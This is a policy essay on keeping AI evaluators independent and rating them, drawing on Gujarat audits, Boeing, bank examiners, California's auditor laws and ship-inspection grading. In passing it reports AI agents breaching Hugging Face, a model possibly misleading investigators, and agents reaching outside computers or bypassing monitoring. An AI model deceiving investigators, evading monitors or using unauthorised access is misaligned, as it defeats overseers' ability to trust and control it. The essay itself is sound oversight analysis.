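A vehicle inspection facility that fails a car loses one of its many customers, but an evaluator with four equally important clients loses a quarter of its work if one leaves. It may also lose access to unreleased models that it cannot study anywhere else. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to the news outlet CalMatters. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. Because evaluators need this access, they would face pressure even if they were unpaid.

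Random assignment would also protect evaluators less than it protected auditors in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were active in the first year of the experiment. If only two evaluators can competently test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a developer has an even chance of guessing which one it will get, and each evaluator knows it will probably be assigned the same developer again soon.

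Back-checks could work better for AI models than for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so an auditor can blame a discrepancy on the weather or the production schedule. A developer can save an exact copy of a model, and a second evaluator can repeat the test on it. The answers may vary somewhat because models usually generate text with some randomness, but the evaluator can measure that variation by running the test several times. Interviews with employees are much harder to back-check.

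The value of back-checks also depends on what an evaluator would lose if one exposed a false report. If the evaluator cares only about money, the loss has to exceed:

gain from a false report ÷ chance of detection

Suppose a favourable report protects a contract worth $2 million to the evaluator. If the authority back-checks one report in five and detects every false one it checks, the evaluator's loss from being caught must exceed $10 million to deter a false report, which may be more than a small evaluator has. If the authority checks every report but detects only half of the false ones, the loss must exceed $4 million. With a few developers and perhaps a dozen important reports a year, an authority could afford to check them all.

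### Hosts and chip makers with a stake

The sums are far larger for cloud hosts. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* describes Amazon, Microsoft and Google as simultaneously suppliers, customers and competitors of the companies that use their clouds, and investors in them. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each have a large technology company among their biggest investors.

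In October 2025, Microsoft said it held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, which had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Three months later, it disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of the commercial revenue it had under contract but had not yet earned. Later investments may have changed these proportions, but a host in that position would have a great deal to lose if its customer failed.

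Chip makers have similar ties. In November 2025, Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Under an agreement made the previous month, OpenAI could become an investor in AMD, acquiring up to 160 million shares as it deployed AMD's chips and met other conditions.

No ordinary fine would outweigh interests of this size. Suppose a host owns 27 per cent of a developer worth $500 billion, and an unfavourable report would reduce the developer's value by a tenth. The host's stake would lose $13.5 billion. If the chance of detection were one in five, the penalty would have to exceed $67.5 billion to deter the host from hiding the problem, and more if the report would also reduce its cloud revenue.

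This calculation leaves out some reasons for a host to be truthful. The host has other customers, government contracts and a reputation to protect, and false reporting could expose its executives to prosecution. An investor also has a reason to discover dangers early, although it might prefer to raise them with the developer in private. A customer that can't easily leave has less power to punish its host. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator points out that moving data out of a large cloud can cost thousands of dollars. That expense might deter a small company, but it's negligible for a frontier developer, which can negotiate its own terms and rent from several hosts.

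Some evidence suggests that investment influences hosts' decisions. According to the Vanderbilt article, the US Federal Trade Commission found that large cloud companies gave businesses they had invested in priority for scarce chips over smaller start-ups. A certifier therefore could not assume that a host treats companies it owns shares in like any other customer, although favouring a customer with chips is different from concealing its misconduct.

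Excluding every host with a stake in a developer would leave too few hosts, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about two-thirds of the cloud market. A more practical rule would limit what an invested host can attest to. Its billing records are fairly good evidence, because its accountants and its customer examine the same figures for other reasons. Its opinion that an ambiguous pattern of chip use looks harmless deserves much less weight.

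### Evaluators that refuse fees

METR has a policy of not accepting payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and relies on donations. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but donors can have conflicts too. One might own shares in a developer, while another might be convinced that AI is extremely dangerous and hope for alarming results. A rating body would need to know who METR's largest donors are and whether any of them can influence what it evaluates.

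METR does accept free use of models. Its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The credits paid for GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to or deliberately misled them. TNW observes that OpenAI was therefore the investigation's subject, its funder and the supplier of its main tool.

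The credits create a weaker conflict of interest than a $400,000 fee would. METR could not pay salaries with them, and the computing probably cost OpenAI less than the listed price. But a developer that controls the credits can limit how many records an evaluator reads. The evaluator could avoid this by using a rival developer's model, but it would then be sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, if the model were good enough and someone else paid for the computing.

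Ownership is a problem even for small evaluators. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, one of the four firms it engaged in November, and that Goodfire declined. If Goodfire had accepted, it would have become part of the company it was examining. Even the prospect of such an offer could make an evaluator's owners reluctant to offend a potential buyer.

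Staff can have conflicts of interest that their employer doesn't. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that evaluators recruit from AI companies, and that former employees may hold shares they cannot sell for some time. Others may hope for a job at a company they examine. A certifier could ask staff to declare these interests and could keep anyone with a conflict off the relevant assessments, though it may run short of experts because the field is small.

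An evaluator free of the developer's influence may still be biased against it. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, as a contractor to analyse the Hugging Face records after he had publicly called for an investigation. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether someone who had taken a public position would weigh the evidence fairly. Publishing enough evidence for others to check the evaluator's reasoning is a better safeguard than excluding everyone with an opinion.

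### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator depends on the developer's employees being willing to explain things to it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, gives the most detailed account.

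On 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing it with anyone outside OpenAI.

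OpenAI says the three safety researchers' dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what they had described publicly. OpenAI did not give details.

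The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and did not say what he had done wrong, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she opened one sensitive message by mistake, because OpenAI had never removed access she had asked it to remove, and she reported this immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

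Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable secrecy rule or punishing critics. Developers need to keep some information from leaking, and disappearing messages make an investigation harder, although Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. But a dismissal can discourage other employees whatever the reason. Korbak said former colleagues told him they were afraid to speak to third parties. The researchers raised the same worry about the company's culture in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

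Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from METR. But METR was one of the four evaluators that OpenAI engaged in November. A certifier would still want to know whether employees answer METR's questions as freely as they did in the summer.

Korbak suggests clear rules on how staff can interact with auditors. A developer could give named employees written permission to discuss specified subjects with an evaluator over an approved channel. An employee who followed the rules would then have a defence, and the employer could point to a specific breach if one occurred. The authority could also require the developer to report when it dismisses an employee who was an evaluator's contact, and to explain why in confidence.

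### Boeing's representatives and resident bank examiners

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing selected, managed and paid the employees who did this work, under the FAA's supervision. They had close access and deep technical knowledge, but their careers depended on the company whose work they were approving.

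In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after an automated system repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes had several causes, but a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee found serious problems with the delegation arrangement. It cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of the representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

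A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA more say in approving representatives and prohibited Boeing's supervisors from interfering with their work, but Boeing continued to pay them. In February 2024, a panel of experts convened by the FAA found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used in layoffs. A ban on interference is difficult to enforce while the company controls its representatives' pay and promotion.

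Examiners who work inside large banks show that where an examiner works matters less than who hires and pays them. A public agency hires them, pays them and decides where they work, and the bank cannot dismiss them. Some agencies raise the money from fees on banks, but an individual examiner's salary does not depend on any one bank's approval.

Resident examiners can still grow too sympathetic to the bank, and they can come under pressure from their own managers. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said the Fed fired her in 2012 because she would not change a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true. An authority that employs evaluators would need to protect them from pressure by its own officials as well as by developers.

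The table compares these cases with the main AI arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Main way to punish bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | Hire another auditor |
| Gujarat's experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Few, since the plant could not replace the auditor |
| Boeing's representatives | Boeing, with more FAA control since 2020 | Boeing | Pay, promotion and layoffs |
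| Resident bank examiners | A public agency | A public agency | Pressure from the agency's managers |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors | End the access |
| A cloud host | The developer | The developer | Move work to another host |

METR's position at Anthropic is weaker than a bank examiner's but stronger than that of Boeing's representatives, because Anthropic does not set the salaries of METR's staff.

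### Could Hugging Face evaluate Anthropic?

Ownership is harder to judge when an evaluator belongs to a large group. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face. Hugging Face has the technical skills to test models and, after July's breach, direct experience of what agents can do. An authority could assign Hugging Face to evaluate Anthropic without consulting Anthropic and pay it from public money, so selection and payment would be sound.

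Its parent's conflicting interests would be a problem. Nvidia gains as an investor if Anthropic does well, and as a supplier if Anthropic buys more of its chips. But Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and Hugging Face distributes open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic has also supported strict limits on chip exports to China, which Nvidia has opposed. Readers could suspect Nvidia of protecting its investment if a report was lenient, or of retaliating against Anthropic if it was harsh. Nobody outside Nvidia would know which interest had shaped the report, so the opposing interests do not cancel out.

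An authority might still use Hugging Face for tests that have published methods and that another laboratory could repeat on the same saved model. Hugging Face would be a poor choice for confidential judgements, such as whether Anthropic's managers take safety warnings seriously. Anthropic could also fairly object to showing its plans for future computing to a subsidiary of one of its suppliers.

### Pooled fees, rotation, back-checks and state assignment

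Pooling fees would keep an evaluator's income from depending on any one client. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, administered by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the evaluators. They estimate that each company would pay $10 million to $50 million. METR's $400,000 of credits would be a small part of such a budget, although an inquiry on that scale also needs staff, secure equipment and time.

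Pooled payment has a precedent in Germany, where more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection organisations. AI companies may be receptive, since Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment.

Contributions would need to be compulsory, however. If four developers each paid a quarter of a voluntary fund, one that disliked a report could leave and cut the fund's income by 25 per cent. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund's administrators to take advice from industry, but a board made up mainly of developers could choose lenient evaluators for every developer.

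Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotation, so that an evaluator cannot work with one company indefinitely. This might keep the evaluator from becoming too close to a client, but Gujarat already had a three-year limit while its auditors were filing false reports. An auditor that must leave one plant still needs the next plant to choose it. Rotation is also difficult in AI, because a new evaluator has to learn a developer's internal systems and few replacements are qualified. Keeping the same organisation but changing the senior staff on an assessment every few years might bring most of the benefit with less disruption.

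Back-checks seem more promising if the second evaluator is independent of the first, but that is difficult in a small field. METR and Redwood worked together at OpenAI, and METR has since hired Greenblatt, so Redwood would be an awkward choice to check METR's work. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the back-checks could not also audit the plants in the experiment, so they weren't competing with the auditors for clients. A government institute or university laboratory could do the back-checks in AI. It would need secure access to saved models and enough computing power to repeat the tests.

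California may go further. In November 2026, a panel of experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state license auditors and consider having officials assign them to AI companies. Assignment would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, the problem Saurous described. The legislature would have to act before officials could assign auditors.

According to CalMatters, the panel also recommended a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing project. This suggests that companies might still pay auditors directly. State assignment would then change who chooses the auditor but not who pays, whereas the Gujarat experiment changed both. If companies could still negotiate the fee, they might press an assigned auditor to do less work for less money, and the surcharge would add to their incentive to do so. The state could avoid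 this by setting and collecting the fee itself.

Officials would also need to understand the work well enough to match evaluators to developers. A poor match could produce a report that is independent but superficial. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which can make it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need. A developer that had invited METR in might answer more questions than one assigned an evaluator it didn't know. Experience with bond ratings suggests that assigning evaluators does have this drawback, but it has to be weighed against the evidence that auditors misreport when the audited company can replace them.

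In a workable version, the authority might choose an evaluator from a short list of qualified candidates and appoint it for several years. The developer could object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest, and only the authority could end the appointment early. The authority would pay the evaluator from a compulsory fund, at a rate that covers the work, and have someone else repeat a sample of the tests. This would come close to what worked in Gujarat, although nobody has tried it on organisations as complex as AI developers.

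These remedies are much harder to apply to cloud hosts. An authority cannot sensibly assign a developer to a host at random, pay the developer's computing bill from a pool, or make it move to a different data centre every three years. The authority can require a host to disclose its stake in a customer and the share of its revenue from that customer, and it can compare the host's records with the developer's and the chip supplier's. Where those records differ, the authority will have to investigate for itself.

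## How intermediaries are licensed and rated

An authority needs to know which evaluators do good work before it can match them to developers. The third premise in the case for delegated certification is that ratings separate good intermediaries from bad. In early December 2026, there was little evidence for this premise in AI. California had passed laws for recognising AI auditors but had not implemented them, and no government appeared to publish grades for evaluators. Maritime authorities do grade the societies that inspect ships, but their method relies on thousands of inspections, and there are only a handful of frontier AI developers.

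### Registers, licences, accreditation and grades

An official list of approved intermediaries can mean several things, depending on what an organisation had to do to get on it.

| Form of recognition | What the intermediary has to do | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Register | File its details and accept some rules | The authority knows who it is and can strike it off |
| Licence | Satisfy the government's entry conditions | It met a minimum and may legally do the work |
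| Accreditation | Show a specialist body that it follows a standard for its kind of work | Someone has examined its methods and staff |
| Graded rating | Submit its results for comparison with a benchmark | How well it performs, if the benchmark is a good one |

Only a graded rating distinguishes between organisations that have all passed the entry test for an evaluator's licence. Likewise, a passenger can't tell which of two drivers is safer from the fact that both are licensed.

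Some labels that look like grades show how much protection a service needs. FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services, has low, moderate and high levels, based on how much harm a breach of the customer's data could do. A host approved at the high level has met more requirements than one approved at the moderate level, but it hasn't necessarily reported more honestly on its customers.

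### California's register and its designated auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register, and SB 813 creates a more selective status called "independent verification organisation" (IVO).

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" after 1 January 2029 without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that state law requires for an AI system. To register, an auditor must list the laws it audits under and any accreditation it holds, describe its services in up to 500 words, and submit a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards it uses and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The statute does not require the Government Operations Agency, which runs the register, to test those claims before issuing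 a registration number.

AB 1405 is stricter about conduct. An auditor cannot assess its own earlier work or take a job in which a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also cannot assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client on the matter under audit. Its report must identify gaps in the evidence and anything within the audit's scope that it did not examine. A certifier could then see whether an auditor had missed a problem or had never had access to the relevant evidence.

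But the auditor is only required to give that report to the client. The agency keeps complaints of misconduct and can share them with other state agencies, but the law does not require the agency to publish them. A buyer could therefore look up an auditor's description of itself without seeing its past reports or the complaints against it.

Legislators also weakened one of the safeguards. The version in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are participating in the audit. Unless the agency adds a stricter rule, an auditor could apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

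Under a separate route, licensed accountants satisfy the law's requirements on independence and competence by following their own professional standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. Accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest and documentation, but a good record in auditing company accounts is little evidence that a firm can detect a model that hides its abilities.

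The register may also be expensive for a small field. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimated cost of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. If 40 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $125,000 a year, which could deter a small nonprofit.

SB 813 sets more requirements for an auditor's ability. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an auditor that the agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has sufficiently expert staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the client's control. An IVO can accept market-rate fees from the developer it assesses, but the fees can't depend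 on the result.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. These procedures must consider false statements, poor documentation, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses, among other things. The cybersecurity rule needs care, because penalising near misses like the two METR disclosed would discourage other evaluators from reporting theirs.

Each IVO will report annually on its methods and on any changes to its governance, its funding or the information in its application. A grade for past performance would need data on how often the IVO missed a serious problem and how many of its clients later had one, but the law doesn't require it to report either.

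Some earlier drafts of SB 813 were more ambitious. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the original bill had the Attorney General designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Those bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. Certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a June 2026 version, in which a state commission would have written a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for safety. The enacted law has neither standard, sets no expiry date for a designation, and does not require developers to hire an IVO.

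The voluntary framework takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The agency originally had until January 2028 to write the IVO criteria. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that Newsom's September order brought that deadline forward to 1 May 2027 and set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for key work on the register. So the first evidence on whether California can tell good evaluators from bad ones may come in the second half of 2027.

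The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for professional conduct and enough resources. AB 1405 supplies much of the conduct framework, but the lack of standards remains a serious obstacle to rating intermediaries. If two evaluators test the same model differently and reach different conclusions, the agency cannot tell which did the better job without some idea of what a good test would have found.

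### From designation to licensing

The same September order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report the governor released on 18 November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as a response to the year's breaches by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The report proposes turning the voluntary designation into a licence that carries duties. Developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state would set the baseline standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed IVOs would turn those standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give the state their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).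 The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that was not independent or expert enough (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

Access to unredacted findings could improve ratings more than the licence itself. An official who read ten complete reports could compare how thoroughly evaluators searched, how they treated ambiguous results, and whether later incidents contradicted their findings. The report also recommends that developers report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, which would help the state match incidents to earlier assessments.

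The licence would still be pass-or-fail. It would remove the worst evaluators if the state was willing to revoke licences, which is hard in a small market. For example, if only three IVOs can test models for help with biological weapons and one loses its licence, the other two may not have enough staff to take over its work. Officials might therefore tolerate mediocre work to keep the system running.

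None of this is binding. The legislature would have to pass new laws, and it was due to return on 7 December.

Virginia seemed likely to license IVOs earlier in the year. Delegate Cliff Hayes's bill, as introduced, would have let organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for an IVO licence (VPAP's *HB797* (2026)). But an executive order President Trump signed in December 2025 threatened the broadband funding of states that regulated AI. Hayes said he turned the bill into a study because Virginia had $1.48 billion at stake (Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026)).

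The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directs the legislature's technology commission to study the IVO model and report by 1 November 2026, but it does not license anyone. The commission must examine the feasibility of licensing only if it first recommends developing an IVO framework. When the governor signed the law, Fathom (2026), the advocacy group behind the model, called Virginia the first state to advance the framework through legislation.

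### European criteria and international standards

The EU has detailed criteria for evaluators but leaves developers to apply them. Its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to use independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk, with some exceptions. The evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and suitable information security, and must agree to protect confidential information.

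The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the developer. SB 813 uses similar wording but omits "financial" and deals with money under conflicts of interest. The difference could matter for an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer at market rates. That evaluator looks financially dependent under the European definition, while the California agency would have to decide whether the relationship affects the evaluator's judgement.

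Under the Code, developers choose their own evaluators, under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office. The Code does not create a list of qualified ones. A developer can proceed without an evaluator if it makes an early and genuine search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. This exception is reasonable when qualified people are scarce, but a developer with very particular requirements might conclude that nobody qualifies.

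International standards offer a more formal route through accreditation, which involves a chain of checks:

1. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, assesses a certification company against ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for organisations that certify AI management systems. It examines the company's procedures and watches its auditors at work.
2. The certification company audits a developer against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects problems.
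3. If the developer passes, it receives a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, a certification company with American accreditation, had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001. The following year, Anthropic's models entered real organisations' systems during badly configured tests. The standard concerns whether a company has an orderly way of managing AI risks, and a company with good procedures can still build a faulty test environment, so these incidents don't show that Schellman made a mistake. But a buyer who took the certificate as evidence that Anthropic's models were safe would have misunderstood it.

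Accreditation is good at excluding incompetent or disorganised certifiers. It is less useful for comparing the rest, because an accreditation body normally announces that a certifier meets the standard without publishing a score. Certifiers also pay the accreditation bodies that assess them, which creates the same conflict of interest as when companies pay their certifiers. The accreditation bodies do at least review one another under international agreements.

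Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. In late 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an evaluation's independence, access and transparency. Anthropic has proposed similar conditions to lawmakers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company wants evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer, read its unredacted risk report and test its most capable models. They would then publish a review stating whether they disagreed with any of the developer's key claims.

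Good work requires these conditions, but an evaluator can meet all of them and still be bad at testing models. These conditions would contribute to ratings mainly through the published disagreements. If an evaluator warned in March that a developer's monitoring was inadequate and an agent bypassed it in June, anyone could see that the evaluator had been right.

### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets

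The most developed argument for licensing private organisations to oversee AI comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while industry self-regulation lacks accountability. They would divide the work as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of harm.
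2. Private regulators develop their own rules, tests and monitoring tools, and apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve the outcome.
3. Each developer must buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the outcomes and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator that falls short.

For self-driving cars, for example, the government could set a limit on serious injuries per million miles. One private regulator might require more sensors, while another relied on simulated crashes. If cars overseen by the first regulator had half as many injuries per mile, the government would have good evidence about which approach worked better, without having had to choose one in advance.

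The main attraction is that regulators would have a commercial reason to invent better and cheaper ways of making AI safe. A developer choosing between two regulators that both meet the government's target would presumably pick the one with fewer pointless requirements. But developers could also pick a regulator for its leniency, as motorists seem to do in New York's emissions testing market. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by judging regulators on results, so the arrangement depends on whether the government can measure those results.

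Legal services in England and Wales are a partial precedent. The Legal Services Board, a public body, oversees several approved regulators, including separate ones for solicitors and barristers. However, lawyers mostly have to use the regulator for their branch of the profession, so this precedent offers little evidence about what happens when companies can choose their regulator.

The IVOs in California's November report resemble Hadfield's private regulators in turning broad public goals into specific tests, and Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report. But California would keep more control by setting baseline standards, and it might assign evaluators itself, which would remove much of the market. In Fathom's version, competing IVOs would write technical criteria and verify products against the state's goals, but AI companies would choose whether to take part.

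All these versions need a way to tell when an IVO is failing. For self-driving cars, the evidence accumulates every day. But a private regulator for frontier AI might help to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen once in 50 years, so the first decade would provide little evidence to distinguish it from a useless competitor.

### How the Paris MoU grades ship inspectors

Shipping has a working system for grading private certifiers by results. Every merchant ship needs certificates confirming that its hull, machinery and safety equipment meet international rules. The country whose flag the ship flies is responsible for these certificates, but many countries delegate the required surveys to classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV. Societies with this authority are called recognised organisations.

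Other governments then check the results. The Paris MoU is an agreement among maritime authorities in Europe and Canada, whose inspectors board foreign ships in port about 17,000 times a year. If a ship is too dangerous to sail, they detain it until the problem is fixed. They also decide whether the society that surveyed the ship shares responsibility. For example, the society shares responsibility for severe corrosion, which must have been visible at its last survey, but not for a lifeboat that the crew damaged last week.

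The grade compares the number of detentions for which a society was partly responsible with the number expected from a benchmark rate of 2 per cent. It covers three years and requires at least 60 inspections. Two limits separate the grades:

upper limit = N × p + 0.5 + z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

lower limit = N × p − 0.5 − z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

N is the number of inspections, p is the benchmark rate of 0.02, and z is 1.645, a constant that allows for some luck. The 0.5 adjusts for detentions coming in whole numbers. A society below the lower limit receives a "high" performance grade, one between the limits "medium", and one above the upper limit "low" or "very low".

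Suppose port inspectors examined 1,000 ships that one society had certified. The expected number of detentions is 1,000 × 0.02, or 20. The square root of 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 is about 4.43, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives an allowance of 7.28. Adding the allowance and a further 0.5 to 20 gives an upper limit of 27.8, and subtracting both gives a lower limit of 12.2. The society would be graded high with 10 detentions, medium with 20, and low or very low with 35.

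The next table applies the formula to societies of different sizes.

| Inspections in three years | Detentions for a high grade | Detentions for a medium grade | Detentions for a low or very low grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Not possible | 0 to 4 | 5 or more |
| 1,000 | 0 to 12 | 13 to 27 | 28 or more |
| 5,000 | 0 to 83 | 84 to 116 | 117 or more |

The first row is the most relevant to AI. With 100 inspections, the lower limit is −0.8, so even a perfect record isn't enough for a high grade. By this formula, a society needs about 180 inspections before zero detentions can place it in the top category. A mediocre society with a true detention rate at the benchmark 2 per cent would get through 100 inspections with no detentions about 13 per cent of the time. The higher minimum reduces this risk, though it may seem unfair to a small, careful society.

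The system has three strengths that an AI rating would need. Inspectors work for port authorities, so neither the shipowner nor the classification society can dismiss them. They count detentions, which are much more common than sinkings and usually happen before anyone is hurt. They also separate the society's failures from the owner's, although this takes judgement.

The grading system also has weaknesses. Inspectors concentrate on ships that look risky, so a society with many old ships may face closer scrutiny than one with new ships. The grades are also so coarse that a society with one detention in 1,000 inspections gets the same high grade as one with 12, and a buyer who wanted the best society would have to look at the underlying figures.

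### Too few developers for a track record

An AI rating based on the same principle would count how often developers with an evaluator's approval later had a serious failure. Suppose an evaluator has approved 10 developers and none has failed. The highest failure rate consistent with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 10, this gives about 26 per cent. An evaluator whose clients fail one time in four would produce such a spotless record only about 6 per cent of the time, but one whose clients fail one time in ten would do so about 35 per cent of the time. (The simpler 3 ÷ n rule for model tests gives 30 per cent here, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

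| Developers with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

To show that no more than about 1 per cent of its clients fail, an evaluator would need about 300 clients with no failures. If there were a dozen frontier developers and the evaluator assessed all of them every year, this would take 25 years. By then its staff, methods and the technology would have changed so much that the early results would be weak evidence of its current quality.

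Evaluators are also hard to compare when each has few clients. Suppose a strict evaluator and a lax one have three clients each. Each of the strict evaluator's clients has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure each year, and each of the lax evaluator's clients has a 20 per cent chance. In 44 per cent of years, no client fails and the two records are identical. The strict evaluator has the better record in only 43 per cent of years and the worse one in about 8 per cent. In the rest, they tie with at least one failure each. A rating body's annual rankings would often give buyers no useful information, and would sometimes point them to the wrong firm.

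A rating body could reach 300 much sooner by counting every model or every month of operation instead of every developer, but that would not solve the problem. Ten models from one company share engineers, code and monitoring systems, so they are closer to one observation than to ten. The rating body would also have to decide what to count as a failure. July's breach of Hugging Face could count as one failure by OpenAI or as hundreds of failures by individual agents.

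Less serious incidents, such as an agent reaching an outside computer without permission, are more like ship detentions. They happen more often than catastrophes and may share some of the same causes. But the evaluator may be the one that finds them, so if the rating counts every incident against the evaluator whose client had it, an evaluator can improve its score by searching less. Ship inspection avoids this because port inspectors look for problems independently after the classification society has finished. An AI rating could do the same by counting only the problems that back-checks find after the evaluator has finished.

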